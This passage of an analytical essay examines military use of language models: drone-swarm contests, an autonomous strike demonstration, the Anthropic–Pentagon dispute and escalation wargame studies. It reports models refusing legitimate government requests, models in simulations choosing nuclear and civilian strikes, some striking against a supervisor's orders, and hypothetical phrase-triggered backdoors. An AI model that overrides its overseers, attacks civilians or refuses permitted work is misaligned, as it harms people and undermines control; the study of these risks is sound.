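These results don't isolate the effect of rounding. OpenAI had already released the base model with many of its weights stored in about 4 bits. EdgeRunner expanded them to 16 bits for training, then compressed them again, and reported results only for the compressed version. In *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (2024), a general study of compression, Abhinav Dutta and colleagues found that a compressed model could get nearly the same overall score as the original while answering many individual questions differently, because about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A force that tests the full model and then fields a compressed copy has therefore tested a somewhat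 different model from the one it uses, even if their average scores match.

The announcement of EdgeRunner-Camo claims up to 37 per cent fewer errors on six new Army tests. That figure is the best result of the six, and the announcement does not name the model used for comparison. All six tests involve answering questions, so a high score on infantry doctrine is weak evidence that a model can direct a drone past a decoy.

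### Translating, planning and choosing targets

A language model can do three quite different jobs in a group of drones, and the risks depend heavily on which one it has.

| Job | Example | What a person could check beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Turn words into machine orders | "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east" | Whether the map shows the right boats and destination |
| Divide up the work and plan routes | Send two drones to search and keep one in reserve | Whether the plan respects boundaries, fuel and timing |
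| Choose what to strike | Decide which of several vehicles is the target | Whether each target is lawful, if the system shows it in time |

The Pentagon supplied the order in the first row as an example for its contest. (USVs are unmanned boats.) Software can display how it interpreted the order before anything moves, so the operator can quickly see if it picked west by mistake. Planning is harder to check because each part of a plan may be legal and sensible while the plan as a whole still leaves the wrong drone watching a village.

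Translating an order can also turn into target selection without anyone intending it. If a commander orders a strike on "the launcher by the bridge" and there are two launchers, the program interpreting the order has to choose one. A designer could avoid this by requiring the operator to mark the target on the screen, so that the program passes on a reference to that object instead of interpreting the description. The program would also need to stop and ask when an order was ambiguous.

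### The Pentagon's swarm contest

The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced a contest that opened in January, with up to $100 million in awards. The sponsors, which include the U.S. Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), want software that can turn a commander's speech, text or touch into action by a whole fleet.

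Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then DAWG's director, wanted commanders to use plain language to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". A commander who states an effect leaves the software to work out which machines should achieve it and how, which is much more than translation. Donovan also called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why.

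The contest's later stages move closer to the use of force. Companies start with software, then move to live machines, then to "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally to "launch to termination". The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* interprets these last stages as finding and attacking targets. It also reports that SpaceX and xAI were working on the entire project, while OpenAI limited itself to functions such as voice control.

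People familiar with OpenAI's part told Bloomberg that its model would translate commands and would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or have authority over targets. In one bid, Applied Intuition was to provide the interface and another company, Noda AI, the software that controls the drones. A diagram in the bid placed OpenAI's software between the operator and the machines, in a box labelled "Orchestrator". That position is consistent with translation, but the model would also sit there if somebody later gave it more to do. Some defence officials were worried about that possibility and wanted to keep generative AI away from control of the drones' behaviour.

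Google withdrew after its ethics review. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also submitted a proposal, even though it was arguing with the Pentagon about autonomous weapons at the time. Presumably the company thought a model could have some role in a swarm without violating its own limits on autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon's contest for software that lets one operator command mixed drone fleets was supposed to last six months. Ten months after it began, Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relayed a Pentagon statement that results would become public when the contest ended. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether they reduced the operator's workload.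 There are no public figures on how often orders are misunderstood, and swarming is still largely unproven in combat, according to TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones*.

How much control the operator has could depend on the workload. CSIS estimates that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small piloted drone now takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. The contest aims to put one person in charge of a mixed fleet. If each of 20 drones needs one 30-second decision every ten minutes, that person is busy for the entire ten minutes. With 40 drones, half the decisions must wait, go to someone else or pass to the software.

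### What Scout AI demonstrated

Scout AI, a start-up that Colby Adcock and Collin Otis founded in 2024, has publicly combined all three jobs. New Atlas describes its system, Fury, as a family of vision-language-action models, which take in images and words and produce actions for a machine.

In February Scout AI (2026) released a film of a ground vehicle and several drones carrying out a mission in central California. A commander stated the goal, and the company's Fury software wrote a plan and submitted it for approval. After approval, Fury gave each vehicle its task and adjusted the plan as things changed. When one drone identified the target vehicle, Fury redirected the others and arranged the next steps itself. The company says a human operator remained "in the loop for supervision".

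In *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, Jacobs draws on a *Wired* report to describe a mission that ended with a drone flying at an unarmed truck and detonating an explosive charge, with no human intervention in real time. A model with more than 100 billion parameters had planned the mission, and models with around 10 billion ran on the vehicles. At 4 bits per weight, these models would need roughly 50 GB and 5 GB of memory, so field hardware could hold both.

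So the commander approved a plan, and on these accounts nobody separately confirmed that the drone had the right truck. By the usual definitions, the operator was at most on the loop, and only if they could have stopped the attack, which neither account establishes. The drone worked rather like a guided missile if the commander had one particular truck at a known place in mind, but as an autonomous weapon if the order covered any truck that fitted a description.

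Scout AI's February announcement emphasises the human supervisor. But in April, when the company announced that it had raised $100 million from investors, it described "a fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission executed by AI agents", apparently meaning the same event.

The film shows that language models can carry an order through to an explosion on real hardware, but it doesn't give a success rate. Neither account gives the number of attempts or mentions whether other trucks were nearby, and the company expected the system to need at least another year before it was ready to deploy. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon adviser, thinks the United States needs such experiments to stay competitive, but also that it is hard to verify that these models behave reliably. Scout AI is nonetheless moving quickly. A TechCrunch report quoted by OODA Loop describes Fury as a model for logistics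 first and "soon for autonomous weapons".

CSIS says nobody has yet fielded full autonomy on the drone itself, and that Russia's V2U has come closest. But later in the same report, it says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems".

### Setting the limits before launch

If the link to a weapon may fail, commanders have to make more of their decisions before launch. War on the Rocks argues that human judgement has always mattered at this stage, because nobody continuously supervises many conventional weapons after launch. That is a good argument for a missile that flies for two minutes towards a radar, but it is less convincing for a drone that searches for half an hour, because the facts the commander relied on have much longer to change.

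American policy addresses this mainly with limits on time and area. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons with autonomy to complete an attack within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If a weapon can't, it must end the attack or get further input from its operator. Scharre (2023) notes that the previous edition mentioned only time, not area. A weapon without a link to its operator can't get further input, so its only remaining option is to end the attack.

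The rule doesn't require a weapon to stop merely because it has lost contact. Under the 2012 edition, which the Department of Defense has since replaced, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms could not respond to a communications failure by selecting and attacking targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen.

Limits on time and place are easier to enforce than limits on the type of target, which depend on software recognising what is in the camera image. An ordinary program can compare a clock with a deadline, or the drone's position with a boundary, and a designer can keep that program separate so that the language model can't change it. An instruction in the prompt to stay inside the boundary would be much weaker, because the model might misread it. But even the separate program needs an accurate position, and an enemy can broadcast false navigation signals.

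Testing therefore has to include adverse conditions. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive lists lost communications, jamming, false signals and decoys among the causes of failure. It also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and a new senior review if changes to an autonomous weapon's algorithms or targets take it outside what officials approved. A sensible test of a language model would use the exact version, compression, instructions and tools that the unit will use. However, Scharre observes that the standard of proof is now lower. Testing once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, and now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do.

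### A drone that loses contact

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to look for a mobile rocket launcher in a 4-by-3-kilometre district. The commander's approval lasts 30 minutes and allows one attack on one launcher. The drone must break off if it detects people near the target or its position becomes uncertain. On board, a language model turns the order into a search plan, an image-recognition model labels vehicles, and a separate program enforces the limits. The drone loses its communications link eight minutes into the search.

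The commander may have agreed beforehand that the drone can finish an attack alone once the operator has marked a launcher on the video. The main danger then is that the drone loses sight of the launcher behind trees and starts tracking a similar vehicle on the other side.

If a drone loses its link before anyone has marked a target, the cautious rule is for it to try briefly to reconnect and then fly to a recovery point. This keeps the choice of target with a person, but it also means the enemy could make every searching drone turn back by switching on a jammer. A commander who expects jamming will be tempted to let the drone continue, which would make it an autonomous weapon for the rest of the flight.

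Suppose the commander has allowed that. Fifteen minutes into the search, staff learn that several families have taken shelter in a barn beside the launcher, but they have no way to tell the drone. Its rule about people won't help, because the families are indoors, where the camera can't see them. By the end of the approved period, the drone will be acting on information at least 22 minutes old. In that time, a car at 54 km/h could cross the district several times. If the approval had lasted only 15 minutes, the gap could not have exceeded seven minutes.

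Searching a smaller area can also reduce the number of false identifications. Suppose the image software recognises 95 per cent of launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of ordinary trucks for launchers. If the drone inspects one launcher and 200 trucks, it should expect 0.95 correct identifications and two false ones, so most of the "launchers" it finds would be trucks. In a smaller area with the same launcher and only 20 trucks, the expected number of false identifications falls to 0.2. The commander can draw a smaller search area on a map, but only before launch and only with a fairly good idea of where the launcher is.

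## Who should be able to change a military model or switch it off?

Anthropic argues that the maker of a model may rule out uses the model is unfit for. The Pentagon wants elected officials and the chain of command to decide, with no company holding a veto in battle. Advocates of what they call decision sovereignty argue that a state should build its systems so that it can replace any supplier's model.

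A supplier can control a model by refusing to license a use, training the model to decline it, sending a changed version later or cutting off the service. Anthropic could write bans into a contract and train refusals into Claude before delivery, but it could not alter or shut down a copy that the Pentagon already had. Much of the legal dispute was about whether this difference between control before and after delivery mattered.

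### How the Anthropic dispute unfolded

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms already banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Nobody in the department had called those bans a security risk, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later found. The department's security agency had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

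The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on the office portal GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft wording for three months.

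On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies, to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied it was essential to it.

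Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the same day that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, though he expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The formal exclusion followed on 3 March under two procurement laws. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

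Challenges under each law go to a different court, so Anthropic sued twice. The dates below come from Lin's ruling and from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| Date (2026) | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California | Lin suspended the government's measures while the case went on |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington | The judges refused to suspend the exclusion under the other law |
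| 27 August | California | Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | The judges upheld the exclusion by two votes to one |
| 13 October | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

### Why a supplier might refuse

An aircraft maker can set a maximum load without having a veto over the air force, and Amodei presented Anthropic's bans in much the same way. In January he told Michael that the bans came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that Anthropic was not questioning the department's expertise in running operations. A developer usually does know more than the customer about where its model fails. A supplier that discloses a weakness before the sale is also more useful than one that stays quiet to win the contract. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

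The comparison works less well for an autonomous weapon than for a cargo plane. The air force can test a load limit, but no one has agreed how accurate a model must be before it is fit to choose targets. The customer therefore has to trust the company's judgement or run its own trials. If Anthropic bases its ban on the model being unfit, it would have to lift the ban for any narrow task where those trials went well, such as attacking warships in an empty stretch of sea.

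Anthropic's argument about surveillance was partly that Claude might not be fit for the task, because it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The labour required used to be a strong limit on surveillance. If an analyst needs 20 minutes to build a file on one person from records the government already holds, files on a million people take about 333,000 hours, or roughly 167 years of full-time work. A language model could build them in days, and each step might be lawful.

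That is a good reason for Congress to change the law, but a weaker one for a company to decide in the meantime, because the company's refusal covers only its own model and the Pentagon can buy another.

### Why a military would reject a veto

Voters can remove a president and Congress can withhold money, but neither can remove a company's board. Commanders, unlike suppliers, also have to answer for the mission and the troops on it. And contract terms are vague in borderline cases, such as how many people must be watched before surveillance is "mass", or whether a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming aircraft counts as lethal autonomous warfare. If the answer depends on what the supplier meant, an officer needs the supplier's opinion before acting.

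More suppliers would make this worse. The Pentagon now has classified deals with eight companies. If each set its own bans, an agent that combined three models would have to follow the strictest of their rules on every point. The America First Policy Institute makes a similar complaint in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). It accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to the "operational uncertainty" when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a system that a mission depends on.

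Michael told the court in a sworn declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to a red line. People defending a base against missiles have no time to wait for such a call. Lin noted that this was an offer to relax the bans, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. Both descriptions could be accurate, because allowing exceptions by telephone is more flexible than a flat ban but still leaves the company deciding case by case, which the Pentagon most wanted to avoid.

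All of this gives the Pentagon good reason to buy from somebody else, which Lin agreed it was free to do. It doesn't justify barring a company that makes army boots from using Claude for its payroll. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for that part of the order.

### Could Anthropic change Claude once the Pentagon had it?

Michael set out the government's written case for the exclusion in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". On 17 March he repeated in a declaration that the company was reasonably likely to do so. In his next declaration, a week later, he left out the claim and discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually told Lin that access to a deployed model was not the department's "true concern", and that they feared Anthropic might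 send a "poisoned" new version.

The government also abandoned the "kill switch" claim in Washington, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas had already set it aside at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him asking the lawyers to forget the "kill switch", because the Pentagon would still worry that the model was unpredictable. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority relied instead on the facts that Anthropic had trained the model, that it could in theory send updates, and that Claude had refused some of the government's requests.

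Training is the most serious of these concerns. A developer could in principle train a model to behave well until a particular phrase appears in its input, and testers who never typed the phrase would not find out. But any supplier could do this, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The majority could reply that a company with public red lines has more reason than its rivals to build those limits into the next version. Lin answered that months of open argument over a contract are poor evidence that a company will turn to secret sabotage.

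Updates add little to the risk, because the Pentagon tests and approves each new Claude model. An update could do harm only if the tests missed something, which is also true of the original model.

The refusals were a real nuisance. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a partisan account, lists refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence. Some of the evidence came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude and not Claude Gov. Still, ordinary testing can easily miss rare refusals. If a model refuses one legitimate request in 1,000, testers who try 500 requests have a 61 per cent chance of seeing no refusal at all:

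0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

A headquarters that sends the model 10,000 requests a day would then get about ten refusals. An analyst who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or read the report unaided, but a chain of agents working without supervision might stop.

But these refusals came from Claude's safety training, and the two bans in the contract had no technical effect. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses" on 27 February, the copy of Claude on the Pentagon's network would have given the same answers the next morning. To reduce the refusals, the Pentagon needed a differently trained model and better tests, and it could have asked for both regardless of the contract's terms on weapons.

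The fear of a veto in mid-battle therefore applies much more to a supplier that still operates its model than to one that has handed over a fixed copy.

### Why two courts disagreed

The two courts applied different laws. The law Lin applied concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. She held that this meant covert acts and hacks, not a supplier's open stubbornness about contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Its rules call for a risk assessment by the under-secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, had written it.

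The law before the D.C. Circuit, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that a company that deliberately trains its model to refuse tasks is manipulating how it works. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that he called this a "certainty", not just a risk. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them as saying the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

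Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), another law firm's account, she believed that this law also requires malicious intent. The wording can support either side. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list of mostly hostile acts, which suggests that Congress meant a hostile act. But Congress wrote "maliciously" before only one item on the list, which suggests that the others don't require malice.

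The majority's reading is very broad, because every supplier with a safety-trained model shapes what the model will refuse. OpenAI's filters would seem to count as manipulation too. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company would become a supply chain risk by warning that it cuts off customers who don't pay. On this reading, the main protection for such companies is that the defence secretary must also judge the risk serious enough to justify excluding them, but Katsas and Rao deferred heavily to Hegseth's judgement. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the two judges' concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

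The courts also disagreed about motive. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and cited Hegseth's post accusing the company of "arrogance". The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The timing doesn't show which court was right, because Amodei refused the term and made his public criticism in the same statement. Hegseth's first order fits Lin's explanation better, because it banned all business with Anthropic, which went far beyond what a failed negotiation required.

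Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott. Steptoe noted in October that the department had still not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly. The request for a rehearing was pending in November.

### When Microsoft cut off an Israeli unit

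Microsoft has switched off some services to a military customer, which Anthropic has never done. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Sources in the unit told the reporters that the recordings had helped prepare air strikes. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians.

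Smith also said that Microsoft's reviewers read the company's own accounts, internal documents and messages, but did not open the ministry's files, because of Microsoft's privacy commitments. The company's records showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. From such records, a company can tell that a customer is storing a lot of data, but not that the data are phone calls or what anyone does with them. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access.

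A supplier may learn little without such sources, as an earlier review by Microsoft shows. In May 2025 the company said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI to harm people in Gaza, but that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. Four months later, after journalists had told it where to look, it cut off the services.

The cut-off may also have come too late to have much effect. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out within days of the August story and planned to put it in Amazon's cloud. A supplier that runs the machines can stop a service at once, but it first has to find out what the customer is doing, and if it finds out from a newspaper, the customer is warned too. For a military planner, the alarming part is that a foreign company disabled part of an intelligence service's computing during a war, based on a newspaper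 investigation and its own invoices.

### The assurance clause

The American government has since tried to rule out that kind of intervention. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, sets out how defence and intelligence agencies should adopt AI. Its assurance clause requires them to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, or to "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval.

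The directive's wording leaves it unclear whether a safety stack run by the supplier, such as the one OpenAI describes, would comply. The approval requirement might apply only to modifying a system, or also to preventing its use and disabling it. The official summary, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), supports the broader reading, since it describes a ban on anyone disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval".

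| Arrangement | If approval can excuse only modifications | If approval can excuse blocking too |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's filter records prompts but cannot block them | Allowed | Allowed |
| Supplier's filter blocks prompts under rules the government has approved | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Supplier can change what its filter blocks without asking | Not allowed | Not allowed, unless the government has approved that freedom |
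| Government runs the filter | Allowed | Allowed |
| Model declines some requests because of its training, in a copy the supplier cannot reach | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

OpenAI's "full discretion" over its filters is hard to reconcile with either reading unless the government has agreed to that discretion and counts its agreement as approval. OpenAI could keep a blocking filter if it asked the government to approve the filter's rules and every important change to them. Alternatively, the filter could alert a government official, who would decide whether to block. Claude Gov, the version that the Pentagon blacklisted, came closer to meeting the clause on this point because Anthropic had no way to access the model.

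The word "capability" is also a problem, because whoever operates a data centre can turn off the machines. Read literally, the word would rule out every commercial cloud. The memo lets agencies rely on "contractual clauses or other means", but a contract can only forbid a company to turn off the machines, and the company would still be able to do it. Agencies will presumably accept a promise from the companies that run their clouds, which would make it awkward to reject a similar promise from a company that runs a filter.

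As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act in ways inconsistent with the memo's policies. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. Companies and citizens can't enforce the memo in court.

The clause may also delay repairs. Suppose a supplier learns from its other customers that a model misreads a common map symbol. It can't correct the military's copy until an official approves the change, even if the repair is urgent. An agency could avoid the delay by approving some kinds of urgent repair in advance, but then the supplier would again have a way to change the model.

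### Making every model replaceable

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes NSPM-11 as a way for the government to manage its dependence on technology it no longer controls. Wei and Shu want to reduce that dependence. A state with decision sovereignty chooses the models, times the updates, sets the limits and keeps the logs. It also determines which outputs may inform which actions and who approves the final action. A military can have a human in the loop and still lack most of these powers if a supplier decides which options that person sees.

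A supplier may influence a military staff without any bad intent. Its model's refusals can limit what the staff can analyse. If only the supplier's documents explain how the model works, officers may be unable to find out why it withheld an answer. Staff may also slowly change their habits to suit what the dominant model does well, until the supplier's policies feel like normal practice.

They propose a system with six layers, in which suppliers provide only the models. The right-hand column applies this system to the earlier example of a suspected missile launcher at a brickworks where families were sheltering.

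| Layer | What it does | At the brickworks |
|---|---|---|
| Input and provenance | Records where information came from and how reliable it is | Marks the intercepted message as unconfirmed |
| Analytical models | Produce summaries and options, never commands | Two suppliers' models each summarise the reports |
| Orchestration | Chooses the model for each task and a fallback if it fails | Sends the task elsewhere if one model is unavailable |
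| Constraint and review | Applies the state's own rules and sends hard cases to senior staff | Flags that only one summary mentions the families |
| Authorisation | Holds back any action until the right person approves it | Waits for the commander |
| Audit and rollback | Logs models, versions, prompts and human decisions, and can restore an old version | Shows which version left the families out |

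With such a system, the Pentagon would have had less to fear from losing Claude, and Anthropic's terms would have given the company less bargaining power. But the design is untested, and Wei and Shu treat the inner workings of what they call the Energetic Paradigm as a trade secret, so outsiders can't check them. They acknowledge that researchers still need to test how well a system survives a change of model, whether its rules stay stable and its logs stay complete, and what happens under jamming, deception or a cloud failure.

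Changing models is probably harder than the diagram suggests. The design translates every model's output into a common format, so the software can work with any of them, but the models are not interchangeable for the people who rely on them. The design also includes "confidence gates", which let an answer through only if the model reports high enough confidence. Suppose one model is right 95 per cent of the time when it reports 90 per cent confidence, and its replacement is right only 70 per cent of the time. Of every 100 answers the same gate let through at that confidence, 5 would be wrong with the first model and 30 with the second. The state would have to test and reset each gate before the change, which is difficult to do in the week a supplier withdraws.

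The fallback also needs a rule for refusals. If the software automatically passes every declined request to another model, the military gets its answer and the supplier loses its veto. But some refusals are correct, such as refusing to help plan an attack on a hospital, and automatic rerouting would discard a warning that the military's own officers might have wanted to see. Sending declined requests about the use of force to a person would keep the decision with the state, but would sacrifice some of the speed the military bought the model for.

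## How do language models behave when asked about using force?

A military that can replace one supplier's model with another's still needs to know how the replacement behaves. The same model can appear reckless in one test and overly cautious in another. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in most of its games in one set of simulated crises, but it refused to answer 95 per cent of the realistic questions that US Army veterans wrote for a different test.

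### The first escalation games

Much of the research builds on a game from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024). Eight imaginary countries, all run by the same language model, faced one another for 14 days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. Another language model worked out the consequences and wrote the next day's summary. The researchers tried five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, in three scenarios, which were a calm world, the aftermath of an invasion and the aftermath of a cyberattack. They scored each action for escalation, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for a nuclear strike.

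Escalation scores rose at first with all five models. Some games turned into arms races and a few ended in nuclear use, with no pattern that would have let an observer predict the escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. The most aggressive model was GPT-4-Base, which a headquarters would be unlikely to buy because it had never had the usual training in which people rate a model's answers.

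The problem persisted in newer models. The same 2026 paper summarises a study by Xu and colleagues of 12 later models. Some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not prevent this.

A staff officer asks a model for a summary or some options, which other people then debate. No military has said that it lets a model run foreign policy. These games can show which options a model tends to favour when nobody objects, which matters if the model drafts the list a commander chooses from. Most of the games lack a human comparison, but in 2024 Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario easily altered their responses.

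### Fifty words and one setting

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the calm version of the game to see how easily a user could make a model less aggressive. They deliberately chose Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model with little safety training, and changed only its temperature and its prompt.

Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely next piece of text. At temperature T, the software raises each option's original probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

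new probability of an option ∝ (original probability)^(1/T)

Lower temperatures make a model's rare choices rarer, including rare nuclear ones. If a model gives two options probabilities of 95 and 5 per cent, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100 per cent, which cuts the unlikely option's chance to about 0.3 per cent.

The prompt changes were almost as simple, each adding at most 50 words to an original prompt of about 1,800. One summarised research on how conflicts escalate. Another asked the model to write private notes, before acting, about balancing its goals against the risk of provoking others. The third asked for private notes about ways to de-escalate, also before acting.

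| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Notes on goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Notes on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The research summary lowered the score by only 8 per cent, so telling the model about escalation had much less effect than making it write about avoiding escalation. Nuclear actions fell from about six across ten games to none across ten games with the de-escalation notes, but if those six came from one or two games, the drop could be luck.

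Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Ten runs per setting of one small model can't support that conclusion. The game also had no way to measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that gave in to every threat would have scored very well. And if one user can halve a model's aggression with 50 words, another can presumably raise it as easily.

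### Choosing civilian targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) used the same kind of simulation to study decisions closer to targeting. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 played 90 crises set in three regions. Drinkall counted how often they chose to strike civilian objects, which the law of war forbids, and gave each strike a simulated casualty value to represent the harm to civilians.

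All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90, so a military that switched between them would also change how often its software proposed illegal strikes. The average casualty value rose 68 per cent, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

That rise is hard to interpret, because human commanders also accept more harm as a crisis gets worse. But it suggests that testers who ask a model one question at a time could miss how its answers change as events build up. A planning tool that runs all day keeps the day's events in its prompt, and its tenth recommendation may differ from its first for that reason alone.

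In a real headquarters, an ordinary program could check each proposed target against the no-strike list and reject a hospital even if the model chose it. This protects only buildings that are on the list and correctly recorded, and the school in Minab shows that records can be years out of date. Drinkall also doesn't claim that these public models predict how systems adapted for military use would behave.

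### Nuclear crises with a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London gave newer models a harder game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident.

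The table converts Payne's percentages into games. Each model has 14, counting both sides of a match against itself.

| Model | Nuclear alerts or threats | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but it reached it twice when the accident rule escalated a choice that was already extreme. Gemini chose it deliberately once, by the fourth turn.

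Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six and lost every game against other models. In games with a deadline, it used them in all eight and won 75 per cent of its games against other models. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so some of the difference could come from other features of those scenarios. A tester who ran only the games without deadlines would have called GPT-5.2 passive, but real staff work involves many deadlines.

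The models' forecasts resemble staff work more than their missile launches do, because planners often want to know what an enemy will do next. In open-ended games, Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that ran up to 1,000. Predictions were much worse when a deadline changed the opponent's behaviour. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted a conventional offensive because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it threatened, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign.

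Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them in any game. A staff that asked such a model for options might get a list with no concessions and would need to notice the omission. The design may have discouraged concessions, since the games had winners and losers and players gained by taking territory.

### Asking the same question again

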